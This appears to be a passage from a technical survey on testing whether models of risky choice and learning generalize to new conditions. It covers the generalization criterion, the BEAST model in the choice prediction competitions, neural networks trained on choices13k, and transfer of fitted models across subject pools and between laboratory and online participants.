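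Busemeyer and Wang traced the failure to a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Without the variance term, the model predicts choices only from the difference between two options' values. If A's value exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. People in choice experiments often violate this rule. A model that divides by the variance can accommodate the violations because the difference between A and C may vary more from state to state than the differences between the other pairs.

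The contest shows that the criterion can identify a correct principle even in a model with the wrong utility function. It can't show that real choices depend on variance, because the variance term was correct by construction. The winning model was also an outside predictor, and it extrapolated because the relevant part of its structure was correct.

### Eight learning models on two card games

The results were less clear with real players. In *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008) had each participant play two card games. They estimated the participant's parameters from one game and used them to predict the same person's choices in the other.

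In both games, the player draws from four decks and learns from the payoffs. In the Iowa Gambling Task, every card from decks A and B wins 100 dollars of play money, but some cards also carry losses that leave the player down 250 dollars after ten cards. Decks C and D win only 50 dollars per card but leave the player up 250 dollars after ten cards. Losses are frequent in A and C and rare in B and D, so the frequency of a deck's losses doesn't indicate its long-run value. In the Soochow Gambling Task, the bad decks win on four cards out of five and lose heavily on the other, while the good decks lose on four and win heavily on the other, so a player who just avoids frequent losses will end up with the bad decks.

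*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) describes the eight models, which combine two options for each of three components. A utility function turns each payoff into a subjective value, using either a weighted average of the gain and the loss or the curved function from prospect theory. A learning rule updates what the player expects from each deck. The delta rule changes only the chosen deck's expectation, while the decay rule shrinks the expectations for all four decks toward zero on every turn, then adds the new payoff's value to the chosen deck's. A choice rule converts the expectations into probabilities of choosing each deck, with a sensitivity that either changes over the game or stays constant.

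Ahn and colleagues scored the models on their fit to choices already made and on their short-term and long-term predictions of the second game. In the short-term test, a model predicts each choice from the player's actual choices and payoffs up to that point, while in the long-term test it predicts the whole sequence. Models with the prospect-theory utility function generalized to the second game, but the best learning rule depended on whether the predictions were short-term or long-term.

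Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from this study. Steingroever and colleagues report that it recommended the prospect-theory utility function with the delta rule. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), two of whom coauthored the 2008 study, write in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks* that it favored the decay rule. They also mention a proposal that the decay rule does well because it captures people's habit of repeating choices, rather than because memory decay matters much. If so, the rule would have an advantage in short-term tests, where the model keeps receiving the player's latest choices. The long-term test is closer to forecasting behavior in a situation nobody has been in, because the forecaster has no such choices to use.

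Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, found a clearer discrepancy between fit and generalization. Their participants chose repeatedly between two buttons in three simpler tasks. In one task, one button always gave a gain of 10, while the other usually gave a gain of 20 but gave a loss of about 90 one time in ten. The decay rule fitted each person's choices better than the delta rule but generalized poorly to the same person's choices in other tasks. Both models had three fitted parameters, so a penalty based on the number of parameters would not have revealed the decay rule's poor generalization.

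Which model performs best can also depend on the group of players. Steingroever and colleagues note that healthy players in the 2008 study of the two card games preferred the good decks, while those in two other studies preferred the decks with rare losses. When they tried each model across its whole range of parameters, the older model, with the weighted average and the delta rule, produced a preference for rare losses in only 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the version with prospect-theory utility and the decay rule. A ranking of models based on one group of players may therefore not hold for another, a problem that Andrews and colleagues' measure of transfer error addresses.

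### What the criterion assumes

The procedure carries parameters from one design to another, so it assumes that they stay constant, a property called parameter invariance. Dai and colleagues checked it with 26 opiate users and 27 other participants, who each drew 120 cards in both the Iowa and the Soochow games. They estimated the parameters separately for each game. For the best of their 18 models, which used the decay rule, the correlations between participants' parameters in the two games ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Even the highest correlation, for loss aversion, leaves most of the differences between people in one game unexplained by the other.

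Weak correlations like these have two possible explanations. People may weigh losses differently in the two games, which would make invariance false. Or the parameters may be constant but the estimates noisy, because 120 choices are too few to measure each person's loss aversion well. Step 3 of the procedure is supposed to rule out noise before anyone looks at the new design.

Busemeyer and Wang suggest checking that every parameter makes a statistically significant contribution to the fit, but the cubic polynomial in their own purchase example would fail this check. Its last coefficient is −0.022, with a standard error of 0.018, and that term accounts for much of the curve's fall at high utilities. The polynomial may therefore have predicted worse partly because it was poorly estimated, rather than entirely because it lacks a theoretical basis.

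Nobody checks the precision of each connection strength in a large network. Binz and colleagues still followed the criterion's basic logic in 2025 when they tested Centaur, after training, on kinds of task they had left out of the training data. But when a network fails such a test, it is much harder to tell which principle it lacked than it was for the six-parameter model.

The researcher also has to choose a test design for which the models make different predictions. Large payoffs were an excellent choice for exposing a missing variance term, but someone attached to a theory could just as easily choose conditions that favor it. Fixing the test design before collecting the data helps. Busemeyer and Wang also describe repeatedly dividing the conditions at random, so that the researcher doesn't choose the division. They expected this to be less revealing than a skillful division, since a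 random draw from the 29 conditions would put large payoffs on both sides of the division. Plonsky and colleagues' forecasting competition has the same limitation.

The generalization criterion can't be applied to some models. Analysis of variance, for instance, needs a new parameter for each new condition, so it makes no prediction to score. If two models each need a few extra parameters for the new design, Busemeyer and Wang thought they could still be compared as long as the number of extra parameters was the same for both. The new design can even be a new kind of measurement. Busemeyer and Townsend had estimated parameters from people's choices and used them to predict how long people took to choose.

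### Whether new conditions should count for more

In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro (2019) argued that statisticians and scientists mean different things by generalization. Statisticians usually test a model on more data from the same process, while scientists want to know whether it holds in experiments that differ systematically from the old ones. Navarro's example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn associations. It accounted for a range of known results, but Navarro was more impressed that it predicted new phenomena.

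Navarro doubted that any statistical method could measure performance on future experiments, because nobody knows what those experiments will be. Navarro and Lee had once collected similarity ratings for nine items that combined three shapes with three colors. The best statistical summary of the ratings placed the items in a space of four dimensions. When they used that space to predict how people would sort the same items into categories, the predictions were very poor. People sorting the items could attend to a single feature, such as whether something was a circle, but the four dimensions did not represent such features separately. The new task had changed what similarity meant. Passing the generalization criterion on one new design is therefore limited evidence that a model will predict the next one well.

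Evans (2020) replied in *What factors are most important in finding the best model* (*Meta-Psychology*) that a model should be judged on all the data, from familiar and novel conditions alike. On this view, novel predictions are useful mainly because they point researchers to experiments that will distinguish between the models, and the results of those experiments count the same as any other data. Evans argued that textbooks should not present the Rescorla–Wagner model as the best explanation of conditioning if other models predicted all the known data much better.

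Navarro and Evans also disagreed about how to evaluate a model. Navarro preferred to check whether it reproduces the main qualitative patterns, because a numerical score may depend on incidental assumptions. Evans objected that researchers can defend any theory by calling its failed assumptions incidental, and that selected patterns can mislead. In one comparison of two models of quick decisions, two such patterns seemed to favor one model slightly, while the full distributions of choices and response times clearly favored the other.

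Evans has a good case if the aim is to explain a process using everything known about it. A forecaster who has to predict outside the known conditions has more reason to weight the new conditions heavily, as the purchase example shows. When Busemeyer and Wang fitted the models to all 500 levels of utility, the fifth-order polynomial beat the logistic curve, scoring 0.006 against 1.75 (lower is better). In a large enough sample, penalties for flexibility would not reverse that result. Yet nothing in the polynomial would keep its forecast at a utility of 6 between 0 and 100 percent.

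Busemeyer and Wang recommended designing a strong generalization test into the experiment from the start, then pooling the data from all conditions after the test to check the overall fit and improve the parameter estimates. Any further claim about extrapolation would need another new design, because the model would already have been fitted to the data from the first test.

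## Predicting risky choices on new problems: machine learning against behavioral theories

Researchers have tested forecasts of choices between lotteries more thoroughly than forecasts of any other kind of decision. In most of the large tests, the new problems come from the same generator as the old ones, which makes these tests easier than the ones Busemeyer and Wang recommended. In the 2018 competition run by Plonsky and colleagues, for example, the generator draws an expected value for the first lottery between −10 and 30 Israeli shekels, then usually splits the lottery into a better and a worse outcome, with probabilities from a fixed list between 0.01 and 1. It sets the second lottery's expected value within about 20 shekels of the first's. It discards any problem in which someone could win more than 256 shekels or lose more than 50, so the competition doesn't test forecasts of choices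 with much larger stakes, such as 10,000 shekels.

### Two classical theories and one pair of lotteries

Suppose lottery A pays 3 shekels for certain, and lottery B pays 4 shekels with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so someone who cared only about average winnings would choose B. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, gave 125 students this choice five times in a row without telling them the outcomes. The students chose B only 42 percent of the time.

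Expected utility theory can explain this by converting money into utility before averaging. With the one-parameter version introduced earlier and α = 0.5, B is worth 2.56 shekels for sure, which is less than 3. If both chances of winning are divided by four, A pays 3 with probability 0.25 and B pays 4 with probability 0.2. This also divides both expected utilities by four, so A must still rank above B under the theory. But the students chose B 61 percent of the time. This reversal is a version of the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

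Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, transforms the probabilities as well as the payoffs:

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\, v(x_i)$$

Here *v* converts a payoff into a subjective value and π converts a probability into a decision weight. Plonsky and colleagues fitted a later version, cumulative prospect theory, to choices made without feedback. With their parameters, a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73, while certainty has a weight of 1, so A is worth 2.72 and B 2.57. In the second pair, the weights for 0.25 and 0.2 are almost the same as the probabilities, and B is worth 0.73 and A 0.67. The theory therefore reproduces the reversal. But a further formula, which allows for noise in people's choices, turns these values into forecasts that 49 percent will choose B in the first pair and 50 percent in the second, whereas 42 and 61 percent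 actually did.

### How BEAST makes the same choice

BEAST has no decision weights. It simulates a population of agents and forecasts the share of them that choose each lottery. As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes it, an agent's choice depends on the sum of three terms. Written from B's side, the agent takes B if

$$[BEV_B - BEV_A] + [ST_B - ST_A] + e > 0$$

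BEV is the best estimate of a lottery's expected value, which is simply the expected value when the probabilities are known. ST is the lottery's average payoff in a small mental sample, and *e* is random noise. For each item in the sample, the agent uses one of four sampling tools:

| Tool | What the agent samples | B's payoff minus A's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes at their stated probabilities | +1 (80%) or −3 (20%) | +0.2 |
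| Equal weighting | Outcomes as if all were equally likely | +1 (50%) or −3 (50%) | −1.0 |
| Sign | Only whether there is a gain, with every gain counted as 4 | 0 (80%) or −4 (20%) | −0.8 |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome of each lottery | −3 | −3.0 |

An agent might make three draws. The first is unbiased and B pays 4, which gives +1. The second uses equal weighting and B pays nothing, which gives −3. The third is pessimistic and also gives −3. The average is −1.67, and adding B's advantage of 0.2 in expected value brings the total to −1.47, so the agent would choose A if there were no noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a calibration in which agents make up to three draws and the standard deviation of the noise can be as high as 7. With a standard deviation of 3.5, this agent would still choose B about a third of the time.

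All three biased tools favor A on average, which is how BEAST accounts for the students' caution. BEAST's predictions also change with experience, whereas the prospect theory equation has no term for it. After each choice from the sixth trial on, Erev and colleagues showed the students what both lotteries had paid, and in the last five trials the students chose B 65 percent of the time. BEAST's agents rely more on unbiased draws after feedback, and a single unbiased draw favors B four times out of five.

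### The 2015 and 2018 competitions

Erev, Ert and Plonsky built BEAST for the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC15). They collected 14 known anomalies, including the Allais paradox, and found a space of lottery problems wide enough to reproduce all of them. Entrants received BEAST and the results of 90 problems, 30 chosen by the organizers to show the anomalies and 60 generated by a computer. The organizers then ran an experiment with 60 more generated problems and published its results only after the deadline.

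Researchers submitted 25 models. Variants of BEAST took the top 12 places according to Erev and colleagues, or the top 13 according to *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016). None of the three entries based on prospect theory placed that high, even though the problems included the anomalies that prospect theory was designed to explain. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* cites the result as evidence that a research community can keep to a narrow set of assumptions for decades when other assumptions would predict better.

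Noti and colleagues entered the best model that wasn't a variant of BEAST. They gave a standard learning algorithm 16 features, most of them taken from BEAST. Their model fit the 90 published problems nearly as well as BEAST did, with a mean squared error of 0.0074 against 0.0071. It predicted the 60 new problems less accurately than BEAST, with an error of 0.0124 against 0.0098, even though they came from the same space of problems.

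Learning algorithms without such features did far worse. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) lists four common ones that received only the raw payoffs and probabilities. Their mean squared errors ranged from 0.055 to 0.074, so they typically missed the observed choice rate by 23 to 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST.

The 2018 competition, CPC18, covered a wider range of problems and had more data, with 210 problems for training and 60 new ones for the test. Plonsky and colleagues scored the 20 entries by squared error and also converted the scores into an equivalent number of observations (ENO). This is the number of people a researcher would have to observe on a problem for their average choice to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

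To see how the conversion works, suppose individual choices vary around the true rate with variance *v*. The average of *n* people then misses the true rate by *v*/*n* in expected squared error. If a model's own squared error against the true rate is *m*, the two are equal when

$$n = \frac{v}{m}$$

In the deli example, if 80 percent of people would accept the man with the wallet, *v* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecast of 70 percent has a squared error of 0.01, so it is worth 16 observations. Halving the squared error would double the ENO.

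The winning entry, a hybrid model, had an ENO of 23.7. The best purely behavioral entry, which was based heavily on BEAST, came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th with 15.2, so its squared error was roughly one and a half times the winner's.

The gap between first and second place was not statistically reliable, and 13 of the other 19 entries (14 on a looser reading of the published count) may have been as good as the winner. The theory-free entry was reliably worse, but it was only one entry, and its makers may have been less skillful or spent less time on it. The result is more convincing because the other teams were free to use any method, and all seven hybrid entries included the forecasts of BEAST or a close variant.

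A second contest in 2018 asked entrants to predict the choices of 30 particular people on problems that many others had already faced. Entrants had each person's choices on 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries beat the forecast that each person would choose like the average participant.

### Why a theory's forecasts help a learning algorithm

The CPC18 winner, later named BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. BEAST-GB's inputs were the numbers that define each problem, hand-made features based on BEAST's mechanisms, and BEAST's own forecast. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the hand-made features or the forecast, the predictions got worse. The full model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the learning algorithm mainly adjusted the forecasts of a theory that was already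 good.

The theory was so useful partly because the dataset was small. Twelve numbers define a problem in CPC18, and 210 problems cover few of the possible combinations. A decision tree also splits on one number at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate even the product of a payoff and a probability. BEAST's forecast combines hundreds of such calculations into a single number, so the trees only have to learn where that number is wrong.

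The forecast can be useful in this way without being accurate. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on choices people made without feedback, first using each theory on its own and then as an input to a random forest. They trained the models on 182 problems and tested them on 48 others.

| Theory | Squared error alone | Squared error as an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
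| Prospect theory with noisy choice | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

Prospect theory without noise predicts that everyone will choose the same lottery, which is rarely true. The forest can learn that roughly two-thirds of people choose the lottery the theory predicts, which removes most of the error. To be useful to the forest, a theory only needs to separate problems on which people behave differently. A theory that got every forecast backwards would be just as useful as one that got them right, since the forest could reverse them.

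BEAST's lead in this comparison is surprising because BEAST was designed largely to explain the effects of feedback, and these choices involved none. It was also fitted to all the training data, while the other theories were fitted only to the kind of choices being tested. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that classical theories were developed from unusual problems, which researchers had picked for their striking results. Erev and colleagues found that most of the 14 anomalies were smaller in their experiments than in the original demonstrations.

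A theory can serve as an input only if someone can state the problem in the theory's terms. Marantz and Plonsky had a language model do this for lotteries described in prose.

### Teaching a network the theory first

Bourgin and colleagues instead used BEAST to produce training data. They generated about 85,000 new problems from the CPC18 space, used BEAST to predict the choices, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. Then they trained the network further on the human data, in very small steps so that it would keep most of what it had learned. They did the same for CPC15 with about 100,000 problems. The first stage fills the gaps between the human data points with BEAST's predictions, so the network no longer depends on the biases of its design there.

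The error on the CPC15 test problems fell to 0.0053, from 0.0088 for the competition's winner. On CPC18 it fell to 0.0048, from 0.0057. These scores are slightly less trustworthy than the competition results because the answers to the test problems were already public. Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers tend to tune their models to published test sets, and that BEAST's score varies a lot between samples as small as 210 problems.

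The experiment also bears on whether BEAST predicts well because people mentally sample outcomes. The finished network predicted better than BEAST, and it converts the numbers that define a problem into a choice rate without drawing any mental samples. So a predictor of new choices in this space doesn't have to run BEAST's process. A defender of simulation could reply that the network started from a model of a process, and that researchers might not have found such a good formula without thinking about how people choose.

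### What thousands of problems changed

To find out how much of the theory's advantage came from a shortage of data, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a set of 13,006 problems from the CPC15 space with an average of 16 participants each. They held out a fifth of the problems for testing. When trained on 1 percent of the rest, about 100 problems, a network first trained on BEAST's predictions had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network that started from scratch. With half of the training problems, the difference fell to 0.0003. With all of them, the error was 0.00945 for the network that started from BEAST and 0.00947 for the one that started from scratch.

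These errors are higher than the 0.0048 on CPC18, but that test had about 120 participants per problem. The errors and ENOs that Plonsky and colleagues published imply that individual choice rates have a variance of about 0.135 around a problem's average. If the participants in choices13k varied as much, the average of 16 people would estimate the true rate with a squared error of about 0.135/16, or 0.008. A network with an error of 0.0095 would then be close to the noise ceiling.

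*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 9,831 of these problems, with about 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. BEAST predicted choices best when the models had only as much data as earlier studies, but an unconstrained neural network overtook it as the data increased. Cumulative prospect theory likewise beat original prospect theory on small samples but lost to it on large ones.

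Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain the pattern as a trade-off between bias and variance. A theory's restrictions protect it from noise in a small sample, but they become a handicap once there are enough data to show where they are wrong. Ho and Griffiths count the 2018 competition as an early success for fairly generic machine learning, but they leave out that the winning entry had BEAST's forecasts among its inputs.

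Peterson and colleagues also used networks to find out which of the theories' restrictions were wrong. They built each theory's structure into a network and let it learn everything the theory left open. For expected utility theory, the network learned the utility curve but still had to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. If the best network of this kind predicts choices less accurately than a less restricted one, the structure is at fault, since a different utility curve is unlikely to do much better.

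| Network | What it can learn | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility and probability-weighting curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained | Any function of the two lotteries | 84.8% |

With about a quarter of the data, the learned utility curve predicted better than any that theorists had proposed, although it had much the same shape as theirs. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one lottery depend on what the other offered. Expected utility theory and prospect theory don't allow this, because they value each lottery separately. Some of BEAST's sampling tools compare the two lotteries, which may partly explain why it did so well on small samples.

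The mixture of theories expresses this discovery in a form people can interpret. It has two utility curves, only one of which weighs losses more heavily than gains, and two probability-weighting curves, one that exaggerates small probabilities and one that leaves them unchanged. Small neural networks take both lotteries as input and determine how to blend the curves. If one lottery is better than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts that people will choose the worse one at a fixed rate. The mixture had about the same prediction error as the unconstrained network and needed less training data. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants.

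Theory remains useful as an input even when datasets are large. Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2024 that BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning models on large datasets and generalizes across experimental contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the vanishing advantage in Bourgin and colleagues' experiment. One possibility is that further training can overwrite a theory a network has learned, whereas a theory supplied as an input stays available. Another is that boosted trees suit this kind of data better than networks do, with or without BEAST. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, take a third approach and rewrite BEAST so that its parameters can be learned by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

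A neural network has also predicted people's choices in two-player games better than the leading theories of strategic behavior. Zhu, Peterson and Griffiths (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games and trained the network on them.

In all these tests, a large sample helps partly because it leaves smaller gaps between the problems. With 9,000 problems from one generator, a new problem from the same generator is usually similar to some of the old ones, and a flexible learner can do well by interpolating between them.

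## Risky choice when the lotteries, people or presentation change

A model that interpolates well within one dataset may still fail on data from another laboratory, country or website. Andrews and colleagues measured this risk using certainty equivalents. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount she values as much as the lottery, such as 3 dollars for a coin toss between 10 dollars and nothing. Many experiments have asked people for their certainty equivalents, often using different lotteries, so a researcher can fit a model to one experiment and test it on another. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, presents a newer version of this joint work, with an extra test and stronger statistical guarantees.

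### Measuring transfer

Andrews and colleagues call each source of data a domain. In their main test, a domain is a subject pool, meaning a group of people who took part in the same experiment. Let *f*_A be the prediction rule that results from fitting a model to pool A, and let *e*(*f*, B) be a rule's average error on pool B. The transfer error is the error on B without any refitting:

$$e(f_A, B)$$

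This number depends on the size of the prizes as well as on the model. In the worst pairs of pools, every method missed by about 20,000 dollars or more, presumably because one experiment had enormous stakes. The normalized transfer error therefore divides by the lowest error that any model *m* in the comparison achieves when fitted to B itself:

$$\frac{e(f_A, B)}{\min_m e(f^m_B, B)}$$

Transfer deterioration divides by the same model's own error after refitting:

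$$\frac{e(f_A, B)}{e(f_B, B)}$$

Suppose a researcher compares prospect theory with a random forest on one pair of pools and gets these made-up results:

| | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Error on B, fitted to A | $6 | $9 |
| Error on B, fitted to B | $4 | $3 |
| Normalized transfer error | 6/3 = 2 | 9/3 = 3 |
| Transfer deterioration | 6/4 = 1.5 | 9/3 = 3 |

Prospect theory is the better choice unless the researcher already has data from B, in which case the forest is better. Deterioration indicates how much a researcher would gain by collecting data in B and refitting. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration close to 1. Both denominators are also biased low because the models are evaluated on the same data used to fit them, so a ratio slightly above 1 isn't a sign of failure.

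### Forty-four subject pools

Andrews and colleagues assembled 44 pools of answers from 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers in each pool. Thirty of the pools came from a single study of 30 countries. The comparison included expected utility theory with one parameter, several versions of cumulative prospect theory with up to four parameters, and two theory-free predictors: a random forest and kernel regression, which relies most on the answers to similar lotteries.

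Both theory-free predictors did slightly better within a pool, with lower held-out errors than either theory in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, the error of four-parameter prospect theory was 1.06 times the forest's, and the error of expected utility theory was 1.21 times as large as the forest's.

Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools, and the ranking changed. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results, as Wu reports them.

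| Measure | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Random forest | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | $2.56–16.41 | $2.46–15.99 | $2.71–31.39 | $2.75–33.62 |
| Normalized transfer error | 1.04–2.14 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–5.33 |
| Transfer deterioration | 1.00–1.30 | 1.00–1.82 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.01–5.29 |

All four models transferred almost perfectly in favorable pairs. They differed in unfavorable pairs, where the forest's error could be more than six times the best achievable. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of pairs, but rarely by much, and in the worst pair its error was nearly 33 times prospect theory's. Expected utility theory was the least accurate of the four within pools, but it had the lowest upper limit on normalized error. Both theories are outside predictors, so their more reliable transfer didn't depend on simulation.

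These ranges also serve as forecasts for a pool nobody has studied yet. If the new pool is like a random draw from the same population of pools, the chance that its error falls within the range is at least

$$0.90 \times \frac{44 - 1}{44 + 1} = 0.86$$

The 0.90 is the share of observed pairs between the two percentiles, and the fraction allows for the new pool being unobserved. (The 2023 paper guaranteed only 81 percent for the same ranges.)

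A new pool may not be like a random draw. Researchers choose where to run experiments, and the places they avoid may be unusual. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues suppose that any given kind of sample could be up to Γ times more or less likely in the new setting. The guarantee for the upper limit then becomes

$$0.95 \times \frac{44 - 1}{44 + \Gamma^2}$$

This is 91 percent when Γ = 1 and 59 percent when Γ = 5, even though the limit has to rise to cover the worst case. Raising Γ weakens the guarantee more than it weakens the comparison between models. Prospect theory's worst-case limit was no higher than the forest's at every value of Γ and every percentile from the 50th up.

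### Why the random forest transferred badly

The forest may have learned quirks of a particular pool. Andrews and colleagues mention a study of neighborhoods with many Chinese residents, where houses with numbers ending in 4 sold at a discount and those ending in 8 at a premium. A forest could similarly learn that some people dislike lotteries with a 4 in the prize and wrongly apply this elsewhere. Prospect theory has no parameter for digits, so it could not learn this pattern.

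The 30-country study provides a test of this explanation. Participants in 29 countries valued the same 28 lotteries, and those in Colombia valued 24 of them. If the forest transferred poorly because it learned local quirks, it should also have transferred poorly between these countries. But the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across the models, and the models differed only slightly on the two ratios.

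When every country gets the same lotteries, a forest can do well by storing the average answer to each one. People in another country may value the lotteries differently, but this lowers a theory's accuracy about as much as the forest's. The change in lotteries therefore produced the large gap in the main test.

Wu reports the reverse experiment, in which the researchers pooled the answers from all 30 countries, treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as its own domain, and fitted models to one lottery to predict another. The theories' advantage was even larger than in the main test. The test is hard for a forest because, when fitted to a single lottery, it can only predict the same amount for every other one. One lottery is also too little to estimate prospect theory's four parameters, but the theory does better because its forecast rises with the prizes whatever the parameters are. Its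 advantage persisted when the models were fitted to three or five lotteries.

A further analysis used only the lotteries in each pair of pools, without anyone's answers, to predict how many times larger the forest's error would be than prospect theory's. The squared error of this prediction was 70 percent lower than that of always guessing the average ratio. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. In three pools, only the probabilities varied. When the forest had trained on one of these pools, its error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs.

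Those three pools make up 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 7 percent. That is enough to account for every pair above the 95th percentile, so the figure of 6.42 may come largely from forests trained on data in which the prizes never varied. A researcher could notice this lack of variation before making any forecast. The ratio of 1.4 better indicates what happens with more varied training data, and it still favors the theory.

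As expected, more varied data helped the forest. Its range of errors shrank considerably when each model trained on three pools instead of one, although the theories still did better. The test also covered only one simple task, valuing lotteries with two possible outcomes, and only two fairly basic learning algorithms, which had no knowledge from outside the training pools.

A language model may have learned a good deal about how people treat money before it is given any experimental data. A January 2026 paper by Liang, Gao and Han, listed in Northwestern University's *Faculty Publications*, proposes a measure of this pretrained knowledge. Hybrid models might combine a theory's ability to extrapolate with a random forest's accuracy, but Andrews and colleagues left them for future work.

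### The same kind of lottery, in a laboratory and online

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) examines what happens when the lotteries stay similar but the participants change. The data for the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition came from laboratory sessions at two Israeli universities, while the choices in choices13k came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The problems in both datasets come from the same space, so a model trained on one should predict the other well if the two groups choose alike.

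The table shows squared errors on the held-out problems of each dataset. The forests received hand-made psychological features as well as the raw numbers.

| Training data | Model | Error on CPC15 | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | BEAST | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| CPC15 | Random forest | 0.0110 | 0.0176 |
| CPC15 | Network that started from BEAST | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| choices13k | Random forest | 0.0144 | 0.0103 |
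| choices13k | Network that started from BEAST | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| choices13k | Network that started from scratch | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |

Comparisons between models are fairest within a column, because each choices13k problem had few participants and sampling noise raises every score on that dataset. The network that started from BEAST had nearly three times the error on choices13k when its human training data came from the laboratory instead of from choices13k itself. The reverse transfer, from choices13k to laboratory choices, was almost as bad. Even with thousands of online problems to train on, the network that started from scratch predicted laboratory choices only about half as well as BEAST did.

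BEAST itself predicted the online choices poorly, as one would expect from a concept shift, in which people respond differently to the same problems. Starting from BEAST reduced the online network's error in predicting laboratory choices from 0.0194 to 0.0138. But BEAST had already been fitted to laboratory choices, so it also gave the network information about how the laboratory participants behaved.

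To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the predictions of a network trained on laboratory data and one trained on online data for the same problems. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12 percent of the variation in the networks' disagreement. Adding features such as the difference in expected value raised this to 58 percent. The networks disagreed most when one lottery was clearly better, and in those cases the online network's predictions were closer to an even split.

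The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for at least one amount. For example, lottery A pays 96 dollars with probability 0.90, and 14 or 12 dollars with probability 0.05 each. Lottery B pays 96 dollars with probability 0.85, 90 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.10. A dominates B, but B's 90 dollars may distract people from this. In 95 percent of such problems, laboratory participants chose the dominating lottery between 84 and 100 percent of the time. The corresponding range online was 62 to 97 percent.

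The researchers suspected that the online workers had simply made noisier decisions. They took the laboratory network's forecast *p* and assumed that a fraction *g* of the workers guessed, while the rest chose like the laboratory participants but less consistently:

$$p' = \frac{g}{2} + (1 - g)\,\sigma\!\left(k \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Here σ converts log odds back into a probability, and a *k* below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50 percent. The best estimates were *g* = 0.276 and *k* = 0.624. If the laboratory network predicts that 95 percent will choose the better lottery, the adjusted forecast is 76 percent, and a forecast of 60 percent becomes 55 percent.

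With this adjustment, the laboratory network's error on choices13k fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153, closing about 70 percent of the gap to the network that started from BEAST and trained online. The adjustment uses only two numbers, but the researchers needed online choices to estimate them, because they couldn't have predicted from the laboratory data alone how noisy the online choices would be. The good fit doesn't prove that 28 percent of the workers guessed. The two groups differed in country, setting and probably much else, and other differences could also move choices toward an even split.

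The forests provide some evidence about hybrids. The forest trained on laboratory data predicted online choices better than BEAST or the network, despite being worse than both on laboratory problems. This may be because a forest averages many trees and so makes fewer extreme forecasts, which happened to suit the noisier online group. BEAST-GB generalized across experimental contexts in Plonsky and colleagues' tests, but a hybrid's ability to do so in a particular case should depend on whether its theory captures what the contexts share.

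### Lotteries described in words

Changing only the presentation can remove a theory's advantage. Marantz and Plonsky give the example of a choice between 1 unit of money for sure and a lottery that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. When the options are presented in numbers, the lottery clearly pays more whatever happens. The verbal version describes the sure payment as a consistent option without surprisingly high rewards, and the lottery as an option for risk-takers who enjoy the excitement of a possible larger gain. From that description, a cautious person could reasonably choose the sure payment.

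The dataset had 1,000 such verbal problems. Marantz and Plonsky used 900 to develop the models and 100 to test them.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal and numerical problems | 0.0110 |
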